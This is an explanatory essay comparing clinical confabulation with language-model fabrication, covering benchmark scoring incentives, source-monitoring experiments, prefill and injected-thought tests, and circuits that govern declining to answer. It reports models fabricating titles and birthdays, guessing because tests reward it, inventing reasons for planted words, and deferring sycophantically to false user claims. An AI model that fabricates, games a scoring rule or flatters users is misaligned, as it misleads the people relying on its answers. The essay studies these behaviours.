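Researchers can't take any sign of embarrassment from a language model at face value, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models can still discourage them from answering "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for that answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its grading guidelines may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

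Their argument depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty (*k* = 0), any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 3, a guess is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

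| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which a guess pays | Average score for a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that the main tests adopt such penalties and state the confidence threshold in the instructions. A test with a threshold of *t* would subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. For a threshold of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula yields 3. Some human exams already work like this, including India's engineering entrance exam, and the American SAT once did.

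"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a few special tests for fabrication would not be enough. If two models have the same knowledge, but one says "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on every test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, and developers mostly use those tests to compare models. Giving the models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still improves the score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

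This argument identifies the best strategy under a given scoring rule, but it doesn't establish that models fabricate because they have learned that strategy. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and compare how often they fabricate on new questions. A model might also fabricate because an internal mechanism that normally withholds an answer has failed, regardless of what its training rewarded.

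Even if the argument is right, guessing for a score is different from trying to please a listener. On most of these tests, the grader compares the answer with a key, so the best guess is the answer most likely to be correct, whether or not a listener hopes to hear it. Some listeners would be happiest with "I don't know". Emsley, for example, wanted references that existed, and three false versions of the same reference were no use to him.

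An experiment could distinguish guessing to maximise a score from guessing to please the user. Suppose a user asks for an obscure person's birthday and adds that she hopes it is in March because she has a bet on it. Her hope is not evidence about the date, so a model that guesses only to maximise its score should ignore it. If the model names a day in March more often than it does without the remark, it is adjusting its answer to please her. The test would be worse if she said she *believes* the birthday is in March, since her belief could be based on real information.

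Embarrassment also has opposite effects in the two literatures. In the gap-filling account, patients invent answers because they are embarrassed not to know. Kalai and colleagues point out that outside an exam hall, "fabricating birthdays will quickly result in embarrassment", which teaches people not to do it. Both effects may be real, since people can feel embarrassed as soon as they admit ignorance, but only later if they are caught inventing an answer. An amnesic patient might forget being caught and so never learn from it, but the selective "I don't know" responses on the battery suggest that most patients retain much of what they learned before they fell ill.

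### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

The gap-filling account assumes that the speaker doesn't know the right answer, but people can also answer wrongly because they fail to use what they know. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many will say two, even though they know that Noah built the ark.

Kim and colleagues looked for the same thing in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took factual questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they counted the knowledge as available but unused. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they counted the error as persistent and took the knowledge to be missing or inaccessible. They also checked that the rewordings didn't give away the answer.

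When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors involved knowledge the model had but did not use, so by this measure most of the errors did not come from a gap in knowledge. Another 36% were persistent. In the remaining 2%, the model never got the answer right but expressed uncertainty at least once.

The 62% may be too high, because the models had many chances to get the right answer by luck. For a typical question in this group, Gemma was right on only about 17% of the rewordings and Llama on about 13%. But some of the persistent errors may involve knowledge that a better rewording would have brought out, so Kim and colleagues treat the persistent share as an upper limit on how much knowledge prompting can't bring out.

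The researchers then added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain. The share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So the models could express uncertainty on most of the questions where they had seemed confidently wrong, once the instructions allowed it. This suggests that the demand for an answer caused much of the apparent confidence.

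These figures don't show how often the model abstained, because a question moved into the uncertain group if the model expressed uncertainty under just one of the many versions. It may still have answered confidently under most of them. The figures also leave out questions that the model got right the first time. If the invitation made it say "I don't know" to many of those as well, the gain in honesty would have come with a loss of useful answers. The share of unused knowledge barely changed, but it could not have fallen, because a single correct answer put a question in that group however often the model also said "I don't know".

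The remaining 4% come closest to the gap-filling account, in which a speaker with no basis for an answer gives one anyway. Methods that detect fabrication by estimating a model's uncertainty missed about half of them.

### Patients and models compared

When they can't answer a question, most confabulating patients are more restrained than language models have often been. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. Inviting a model to abstain doesn't always prevent this. DeepSeek gave false birthdays for Kalai in reply to a prompt that included such an invitation.

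Newer evidence is more limited than it looks. Kim and colleagues published their results in October 2026, but they tested two small, older models, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often the leading models of late 2026 decline to answer. Their questions also had known answers, so the results show what a model does when a question goes beyond its knowledge. It may behave differently when asked about a person or a book that doesn't exist.

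The comparison with patients has a similar problem. Nobody could be expected to remember 13 March 1985, but a dissertation's title is on public record, and someone who knew Kalai's work might well give it. Asking for the title is closer to asking about recent events, a kind of question on which patients do confabulate. A fairer comparison would use questions like the one about Marilyn Monroe's father, to which people normally answer "I don't know". The battery's questions about the patient's own past can't be used, because a model has no personal past to remember.

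Patients and models differ more clearly in what determines whether they decline to answer. The patients in the 2016 study declined or confabulated depending on the question, within a single test. The question affects models too, but they are also very sensitive to how they are set up. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding one instruction turned most of the persistent errors into expressions of uncertainty. By contrast, switching on written reasoning made the small model in *The Character of Confabulation* stop refusing questions altogether.

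LM, who had an answer for any date and any detail, is the patient who most resembles a model that answers every question. But LM did this consistently, and his doctors could find no reason for it. A model that answers everything under one instruction may express uncertainty under another, so its behaviour seems closer to that of a student who has heard there is no penalty for guessing than to LM's condition.

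## Telling where information came from

A hospital patient who says he went to work yesterday may have a real memory of going to work and be wrong only about when it happened. He has misjudged where the memory comes from. Making that judgment is called source monitoring. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the main theory of it and discusses confabulation as one way it can break down.

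### Memories without labels

The theory's central claim is that memories carry no label of their source, so people have to infer it. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the kinds of clue a memory may contain: sights and sounds, a time and place, meaning and emotion, and traces of the thinking that went into it. Someone who remembers how a news story sounded, but no pictures, will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

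Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined or thought. On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the thinking that produced them. But the two kinds of memory overlap, so someone who vividly imagines a word in a friend's voice may later be sure that the friend said it.

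*Brain stimulation and elicited memories* illustrates this with an imaginary patient taking a screening test for dementia. The examiner reads out "rabbit", "watch" and "truck" and later asks him to recall them. He recalls the first two and hesitates. Then "bicycle" comes to mind, and after some thought he decides that he remembers the examiner saying it. The false memory arises when he accepts the word, which he could have dismissed as a guess.

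People don't always apply the same standard before accepting a memory. They make fewer errors when someone asks them to consider several possible sources, but their goals and the people around them can make them less careful. The theory therefore allows for motives to influence what people accept as a memory. A patient who wished that his family had visited might accept a faint image of them at his bedside as a memory.

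On this view, patients confabulate because brain damage has left them with poor clues or impaired their ability to weigh those clues. Schnider reports that confabulating patients may recall living through events that they have only talked about, which fits this view well.

### The clinical objection

Schnider nevertheless doubts that failed source monitoring causes the behavioural form of confabulation, in which patients act on their false accounts. These patients do have trouble with source memory, but Schnider points out in his 2003 review that some people with the same trouble have no amnesia and don't confabulate.

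Ten years later he wrote more bluntly that source-memory tasks have "no predictive value" for the behavioural form, citing work by Johnson's own group. These tasks take conscious effort and engage the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, whereas patients who act on their confabulations typically have damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or regions connected to it.

Schnider also doubts that losing track of sources would make patients so certain. A person who can't tell whether he arranged a meeting or only imagined it might be unsure. And good source monitoring might not have helped the retired psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy to see her patients. She had seen patients for years, so she could have correctly judged those memories to be real. Her mistake was thinking they still applied, which Schnider attributes to a failure of reality filtering. He adds that patients who take passing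 thoughts for present reality will also store them as real. This would explain why they later recall events they had only talked about, so that observation fits his account as well as it fits Johnson's.

The objection is strong for patients who act on their confabulations. It is much weaker for the imaginary patient's "bicycle", which is an intrusion, and intrusions occur independently of the behavioural form. Language models' false answers mostly resemble provoked confabulation, so source monitoring is still worth testing in them.

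### Asking a model who supplied a word

The claim that memories carry no labels is only half true of a language model. A chat model receives a conversation with markers showing which messages came from the user and which were its own. But what it learned in training has no such markers, because training changes its weights without recording which text caused which change.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested how well models keep track of sources within a conversation, using a task adapted from one psychologists use with people. In each trial, the model received either two related words or one word and a blank. It had to repeat the second word or fill in the blank with a word of its own, and rate how related the two words were. Then it judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied to it) or "internal" (its own), and rated its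 confidence from 1 to 6.

The researchers tested six open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4, and four versions of Google's Gemma 3. In the first experiment, the models judged each word's source soon after producing or repeating it, either in the same reply or a few messages later. Every model identified all of its own words correctly.

This perfect score is less impressive because several models leaned towards answering "internal". Scores on supplied words varied widely. When the steps were in separate messages, Llama 3.3 70B identified all of them, while Gemma 3 12B, the smallest model, identified only 47.9%. Llama identified 94.4% when it did everything in one reply.

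Some of the errors arose when the model copied the words, before it judged their source. When Gemma 3 12B had to do everything in one reply, it miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words. If a model replaces the user's word with one of its own, it isn't clear what the right answer about the source would be. With separate messages, the same model miscopied only 10.4% of the words, but it still identified the source of barely half of the rest.

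In the second experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before any questions about sources. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to judge where the second had come from. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each trial on whether it was correct.

| Judgements after the delay | Own words correct | Supplied words correct | Average of the two |
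|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

The models' main error was attributing their own words to the user, which they did more than 60% of the time without feedback. Feedback removed the imbalance between the two kinds of word but left the average almost unchanged, so across the six models it mostly shifted which answer they favoured. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. In the shorter runs, feedback led Gemma 3 12B to systematically swap the two sources.

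Llama 3.3 70B was the exception. In the shorter runs without feedback, it could tell the sources apart about as well as someone who favours neither answer and is right 84% of the time. Llama 4 is larger overall but did no better than some of the small models. It uses only part of its network for each token, and Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the size of the active part matters more than the total, but six models are too few to settle that.

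After the delay, the models' confidence was no guide to whether they were right. Within a run, they were on average 0.001 points more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, on the six-point scale. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

People who did a similar task with the same materials also tended to think they had seen words they had only imagined, and they were as confident when they were wrong about those words as when they were right. But the cause may differ. Closely related words encourage this error in people because they come to mind so easily that they leave few traces of thinking. In the models, how closely the words were related had almost no effect on judgements about their source.

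"Delay" also means something different for a model. A person has to rely on memory, whereas a model can in principle look back at the conversation and check whether the user's message contained a word or a blank. Most of these models failed to use a record that should have been available to them. However, the researchers left the limit on conversation length at the software's default. If a long run exceeded that limit, the model would have lost the early word pairs and could only guess.

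The word-pair task does not test whether a model can tell where its facts came from. When DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, nobody had mentioned that date to it. It would have been useful for the model to judge whether the date came from its training text or was just a plausible way to finish the sentence. A model could score perfectly on the word pairs and still be unable to make that distinction.

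### Recalling, reading and choosing between them

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is about the many systems that give a model a document and ask it to answer from that document. If the model also saw the document in training, it may recite what it learned instead of reading, and nobody can tell which it did from the answer because both can produce the same text.

Computational Reality Monitoring is a method for predicting whether a document was in a model's training data. It runs the model twice, once with the document and once without, and compares the activations at many of the model's layers, the successive stages of processing. A classifier then makes the prediction from the differences. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training document above one from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored between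 0.71 and 0.95 on nine small and medium-sized open models, while methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

This shows at most that a document is familiar to the model, not that the model relied on its memory of it. Yu and colleagues state that the method cannot certify which source any single answer used. A person may likewise recognise a story from last week's newspaper and still reread it before answering questions about it.

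Even the evidence for familiarity has a weakness. The "training" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "new" ones from after February 2018. All nine models came out years later, so their developers may have trained them on many of the newer passages too. The classifier may have partly detected how old a passage was. Matching passages by topic barely changed the scores, but it would not remove differences in age. On another set of Wikipedia passages, the method did no better than chance, which Yu and colleagues attribute to how that set was divided.

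When a document contradicts what the model learned, the answer does show which source it followed. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false statements, such as that grass is purple, and then asked for the colour of grass. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed the false statement 90% of the time when told that grass was "definitely" purple, and 14% of the time when told that this was an unverified rumour. The model was therefore sensitive to how reliable the claim was supposed to be, and judging reliability is one purpose of source monitoring.

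To find out how the model did this, Shih and colleagues identified an activation pattern that differed between authoritative and doubtful wording. They then swapped the pattern's strength between matching pairs of prompts, so that the model processed the rumour with the value from the confident statement and vice versa. They report that this closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while random swaps had almost no effect.

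These percentages add together the effects of swapping in both directions, so a swap that completely reversed the model's behaviour would score 200%. The average shift in each direction was therefore between 15% and 34% of the gap. The pattern affects the choice, but most of the effect of the wording must depend on something else.

A model can also contain information about a claim's authority without using it in this way. For questions about countries and US states, the researchers could read a claim's authority from the activations almost perfectly. But changing that signal at any one layer barely affected the answers, even though the wording itself had a large effect.

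They also found that changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted Qwen's choices by only about one percentage point, whereas attributing the claim to a credible source or citing evidence had much larger effects. If the model followed false claims to please the speaker, one might expect the speaker's certainty to matter more. But the model only had to complete a sentence with a colour, so the test may not have triggered whatever makes a chatbot give in to an insistent user.

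### Words placed in a model's mouth

Developers can write part of a model's reply and have the model continue from there, which is known as prefilling. Because the inserted words are labeled as the model's own, prefilling can test whether a model relies on that label or also uses other clues to identify what it wrote.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes such a test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. They forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that it was an accident.

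The researchers then repeated the test, but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the text before the forced word. The model now tended to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In the "bread" example, its response went on to describe this reason as bizarre and back away from it. In another example, the reason was plausible enough that the model kept it.

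Adding the pattern later, while the model was processing the question about what it had meant, did not have a similar effect, so the result wasn't simply due to the concept of bread being active when the model answered. The model seems to have checked the forced word against its own earlier activity, much as people use traces of their thinking to decide whether an idea was theirs. When the researchers planted a false trace, the check gave the wrong answer. The invented reason also resembles the shoppers' explanations for picking the garment on the right.

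This could happen even if the model had stored nothing like an intention. It may have estimated how likely it was to say "bread" after the earlier text, and the planted pattern would have made the word seem more likely. Either way, its judgement depended on more than the label, since the label attributed the word to the model both times.

A related experiment shows how limited this ability is. The researchers planted a concept in Claude Opus 4.1's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Even with the best settings, it detected and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this experiment with large open models. These models could detect that something was odd even when they couldn't reliably say what it was, and they tended to name common, concrete things instead.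 They filled in the rest from a partial clue, which is close to what the imaginary patient did with "bicycle".

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues put answers into conversations that went against the model's usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these answers as not its own, and it never disowned an answer it had written. But models often went back to their usual answer without reporting the tampering.

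Wang and colleagues found that these two reactions depend on different clues. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model reported the insertion, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without reporting the inserted text as foreign. The word-pair results also call for caution, because Ranjan and colleagues measured only models' answers to questions about sources.

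### When a lost source looks like pleasing

Suppose a user writing a travel guide mentions that a museum opened in 1962, when it actually opened in 1926. Twenty messages later, she asks for a timeline of the city, and the model lists the museum under 1962 without comment. The model may have lost track of the fact that the date came only from her and treated it as established, even though the result looks like sycophancy.

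The model's own replies could make this more likely. If it wrote "since the museum opened in 1962" in an earlier message, the date now appears in the conversation under both the user's label and the model's. People can make a similar error, called delayed suggestibility, when they later remember something a questioner only implied.

The most common error in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment suggests another possibility. The model might invent the date itself, later attribute it to the user, and then defer to it because it seems to be hers. This would look like an attempt to please her, even if the model had no tendency to please when it invented the date. The experiment did not test whether models go on to rely on words they have wrongly attributed, so this remains speculation.

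Losing track of where a claim came from can't explain the most familiar kind of sycophancy, though. When a user objects that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model immediately apologises and agrees, the objection is the latest message in the conversation, and the model's apology treats the claim as the user's. The model has identified the source correctly and still given way to it.

In the museum example, an experimenter could separate the explanations by changing what the user wants. One user would say that the museum opened in 1962, and another would say that her brother insists on 1962 but she thinks he is wrong. If the date appeared equally often in both timelines, a tendency to please could not be the reason, because the second user doesn't believe it. The experimenter could also ask the model where it got each date before it writes the timeline. If the model then checked or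 dropped 1962, it had the source information but had not been using it. If it correctly answered that the user had supplied the date and still listed it as fact, the problem would be relying too heavily on the user or agreeing with her too readily, rather than a failure of source monitoring.

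## Checking a memory before speaking

Healthy people also sometimes retrieve the wrong memory. Someone trying to recall last night's dinner may think of Tuesday's, notice the mistake and correct it before saying anything. According to two accounts of confabulation, brain damage disables this kind of check, so a false or outdated memory gets through. The accounts differ on what the check detects and how early it happens.

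### Strategic retrieval and the feeling of rightness

Moscovitch and Gilboa attribute confabulation to a failure of strategic retrieval, the process of deliberately searching for a memory and checking the result. Suppose a doctor asks a man who has been in hospital for three weeks what he ate last night. The question cues a memory of eating stew at home. He rapidly and unconsciously judges whether this memory fits the question. If it seems to fit, he has a "feeling of rightness" and tends to accept it. He could still reject the memory after slower checks, for instance by reasoning that he can't have eaten at home because he was in hospital.

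Either the quick process or the slower checks can fail, according to Triviño and colleagues' summary of the account. They also describe a variant by the psychologist Ciaramelli, in which patients process too much irrelevant information, which inflates the feeling of rightness. The man might remember the smell of the stew and the sound of his wife's voice. These details make the memory convincing, but they don't show that the meal was last night.

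*Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing explanations, presents the latest version of strategic retrieval as able to incorporate the useful parts of the others. That breadth makes the account harder to test. An account that allows for a fault in the search, the quick feeling or the slow check can fit almost any patient unless a separate test shows which one failed.

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex, provides some evidence that searching and checking are separate from memory itself. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews a study in which patients with this damage could describe a single moment from their past in as much detail as healthy people, while patients with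 damage around the hippocampus could not. But in another study, patients with ventromedial damage did poorly when describing a whole event, and the review reaches no firm conclusion about how well their memory works.

The brain-scanning study *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring* found that people with less activity in part of the same region more often mistook things they had imagined for things they had seen. According to the study, this might reflect a weaker feeling-of-rightness check, but the region's exact role is unclear.

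### Reality filtering

Schnider proposes a much more specific check, which determines only whether a memory concerns the present. He tests this with a picture task in which people say whether each picture has already appeared in the current run.

People can easily do the first run by familiarity alone. A teapot looks new when it first appears, so the answer is "no", and it looks familiar when it comes back, so the answer is "yes". The second run uses the same pictures, so the teapot looks familiar straight away. The right answer is still "no" at its first appearance in that run, so the person now has to separate "I have seen this" from "I have seen this in the current run".

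Healthy people manage this without effort, and amnesic patients who don't confabulate do about as well in the second run as in the first. Patients who act on their confabulations make many more false positives, saying "yes" to pictures appearing for the first time in that run. They did so even when the researchers left 30 to 60 minutes between the runs, compared with one minute for healthy people. The increase in false positives correlated closely with how disoriented the patients were. When patients' performance on the task recovered, they also stopped confabulating and acting on false ideas.

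Electrical recordings from healthy people suggest that the check happens early. In the first run, the brain's responses to new and repeated pictures differed about 400 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In the second run, the difference came at 200 to 300 milliseconds, when every kind of picture produced a negative wave over the front of the head except those that had not yet appeared in that run, which are the ones patients get wrong. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory belongs to the present before the person recognises exactly what the memory is. If so, a patient whose filter has failed would have no reason to doubt a memory by the time he became aware of it.

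When Schnider's group overlaid brain scans of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months, the damage overlapped most at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, near the midline. The same area was active in healthy people doing repeated runs of the task. But only a minority of people with a typical lesion there have lasting confusion, and nearly all of those eventually recover.

Schnider thinks this area can act as a filter because it already does a similar job in other animals. Animals that have learned to expect a reward after a signal must stop expecting it when the reward no longer comes. Psychologists call this extinction. Monkeys with damage to the corresponding area have particular trouble with it, and many neurons there fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy to see her patients had a comparable problem, since she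 kept expecting to find them even though she never did.

His group tested the idea by asking amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients who confused reality learned the correct face as well as the others did, but had more difficulty switching when the target moved to the other face.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts include a fast, unconscious process. In strategic retrieval, it checks whether a memory fits the question, while in reality filtering, it checks whether the memory applies now. The young lawyer who searched the hospital for her court files had real memories of such work. Those memories could have passed the first check if the question was about her career, but they could not have passed the second because they no longer applied.

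Gilboa and his colleagues found confabulating patients who failed both Schnider's task and a task that involved telling very similar items apart. One faulty check could explain both failures. However, Schnider's group found that in healthy people the two tasks produce electrical signals of opposite polarity at 200 to 300 milliseconds. Schnider therefore thinks the tasks depend on separate processes and accepts that some patients may have lost both.

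The accounts also differ over the slower checks. If patients act on their confabulations because these checks fail, they should do badly on tests of planning and mental control. In Schnider's studies, they did no worse on these tests than equally amnesic patients who didn't confabulate. But standard tests may miss the problem, because a patient might be able to check his memories when told to and still not do so on his own.

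A low rate of false answers doesn't prove that someone can tell true from false, because deliberate caution can hide a faulty filter. One of Schnider's patients was so wary of the second run that he answered "no" to every picture, and so made no false positives. The researchers then told him that correct "yes" answers would count too, and when he repeated the task he showed the usual confusion.

Schnider claims less for his account than Moscovitch and Gilboa do for theirs. He uses reality filtering to explain only the behavioural form of confabulation, and notes that most patients who give false answers in conversation have a working filter. He also concedes that his task may predict confusion poorly when researchers select patients by the cause of their damage instead of matching them for the severity of their amnesia.

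### Teaching patients to check

If confabulating patients can still check their memories but don't, training might help them quickly. Triviño and colleagues tested a treatment on their 20 patients, all of whom had been confabulating for at least three months. Ten received nine sessions over three weeks while the other ten stayed on a waiting list.

In each session, patients learned 12 items, such as words, news stories or photographs from their own lives. They tried to recall the items immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then went through every answer and showed the original material again so that patients could see their mistakes. She told them to pay closer attention and think before answering, and said that not answering was better than guessing.

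Before and after the three weeks, both groups did three sessions without feedback, using different material. These were the average results:

| Group and time | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting list, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting list, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

The treated patients confabulated far less, while the waiting patients got slightly worse. When five of the waiting patients later received the treatment, their average fell to 11.0 confabulations. All ten treated patients had been acting on their confabulations in daily life, but relatives and therapists reported that only one still did so after treatment, about once a week or less. All ten waiting patients were still doing so daily when their three weeks ended.

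Triviño and colleagues argue that nine sessions could not have rebuilt processes that the injury had destroyed. They conclude that the slower checks had survived but that the patients were not using them. Normally, a conflict between two memories prompts a person to check. They suggest that in these patients one memory dominates too early and too easily, so nothing prompts the check. The treatment may have taught patients to check anyway. This explanation combines an early fault, as in Schnider's account, with intact later checks like those Moscovitch and Gilboa describe.

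The treated patients answered about as often as before, but the share of their answers that were correct rose from about 42% to 84%. If they had only become stricter about what they accepted, they should have said "I don't know" where they used to confabulate. They may have rejected the first memory that came to mind and searched until they found a better one, which would fit strategic retrieval well, or they may have paid more attention while learning the items, as the therapist had told them to. Their scores for learning and recall on standard memory tests did not improve significantly, which counts somewhat against greater attention as the whole explanation, but the trial did not separate the two explanations.

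The trial also did not include Schnider's picture task, so it can't show whether the patients' filters recovered or the patients learned to work around them. The study was small, and the researchers did not assign patients at random. They assigned later patients to groups by home address. The waiting patients received no alternative therapy, so some of the benefit could have come from a therapist's regular attention. Only five treated patients had a later test, so there is little evidence that the benefit lasts.

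### Known names and the default to decline

Language models have something that resembles a quick check before answering. Researchers found it with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature may respond to something specific, such as French text or the name of a famous person.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers, they found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. The first responded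 to "Michael Jordan" and the second to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

The researchers used activation steering to show that these features affect whether a model answers. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect overall but could make the model fabricate. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

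The unknown-name feature encourages the model to decline and also weakens the parts of the network that look back at the name and extract facts about it. It therefore acts while the facts are being retrieved, whereas the checks in the clinical accounts judge a memory after it has come to mind.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how such features act on one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The process works roughly like this:

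1. Any message in the chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the push to decline.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress the features that favour declining.
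4. With those features suppressed, whatever else the question has activated determines the answer.

Three names show how this can succeed or fail:

| Question | Recognition | Features favouring "can't answer" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strong | Weak or inactive | Basketball, which is correct |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | None | Active | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weak | Partly suppressed | Names a famous paper that Karpathy did not write |

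The model did not recognise Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, so its default of declining to answer stayed on. Andrej Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and recognising his name was enough to suppress the default, even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper in his field that he did not write. This was a reasonable guess given that the model was going to answer, but it should have declined.

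To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the recognition features while the model processed the question about Karpathy. The "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer. When they strengthened the recognition features in the question about Batson, the "can't answer" features became less active and the model fabricated a paper.

The explanation is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to change the answers. The Karpathy example is also a single case. Ferrando and colleagues can't supply more, because they left out names for which a model got some facts right, but too few for the name to count as known. This kind of error seems most likely with those half-known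 names.

### Familiarity without the facts

Some patients make a similar error, called recollective confabulation, in which a new place or event feels familiar and they construct an earlier encounter to explain the feeling. Gerrans (2014) discusses it in *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu*, drawing on the psychologist Moulin, who proposes that a fast signal of familiarity normally starts the search for details. When the signal is false, the patient's fairly intact recollection supplies details to justify it.

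The patient's feeling of familiarity is mistaken, however, whereas the model was right to treat Karpathy's name as familiar. Its error was closer to a misplaced feeling of rightness, because it answered as if recognizing his name meant knowing his papers. The circuit that the researchers traced did not then compare the chosen paper with a list of its authors, which is roughly what a slower check would do.

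Reality filtering and the circuit in Claude also have opposite defaults. Memories count as current unless Schnider's filter marks them otherwise, so a patient who loses the filter accepts too many memories as current. Claude declines to answer by default, so losing the recognition features should make it decline too often. Removing Gemma 2's unknown-name feature is the change to that model that most resembles an orbitofrontal lesion, because it removes a signal that stops the model from answering.

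Fabrication depends on the type of fact requested as well as on recognition. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about invented people and things, so a good recognition check should have made the models decline every time. Instead, they fabricated much more often for some types of fact than for others. The paper proposes that models store some relations in a general form, almost like a formula that can produce an answer for any name, even one the model has never seen. Relations that measured as more formula-like tended to produce more fabrication, with correlations across types of fact between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model.

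Teaching models to decline seems to work least well for errors that draw on real knowledge of the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) calls these "associated" errors, and the Karpathy answer looks like one. In the study, models were trained to decline 1,000 questions that had produced the other kind of error, which doesn't draw on knowledge of the subject. They then declined only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors. Training them directly on associated errors raised this only to 33%. According to the study, the activations behind these errors differ too much from one subject to another for a model to learn a general rule.

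### What this leaves for the wish to please

None of these steps involves what the user wants. The model fabricates a paper by Karpathy because it recognises his name, and it would probably do so whether the false title pleased or annoyed the user. Fabrication also doesn't require a user. When the Anthropic researchers gave Claude the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "pickleball", although Batkin was an unknown name. In a normal chat, the model declined to name his sport.

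Someone who suspects that models fabricate to please could reply that post-training determines how much recognition a model needs before it stops declining by default. That default seems to come from post-training, since Claude declined to name Batkin's sport only in the chat format. Ferrando and colleagues found that features from Gemma's base model control when the chat model declines, which suggests that post-training put an existing recognition signal to a new use. Gemma's developers deliberately included examples of declining in that training. If human raters also preferred a confident answer to an apology, the same training would have pushed the model toward answering, and faint recognition of a name might then be enough to produce an answer.

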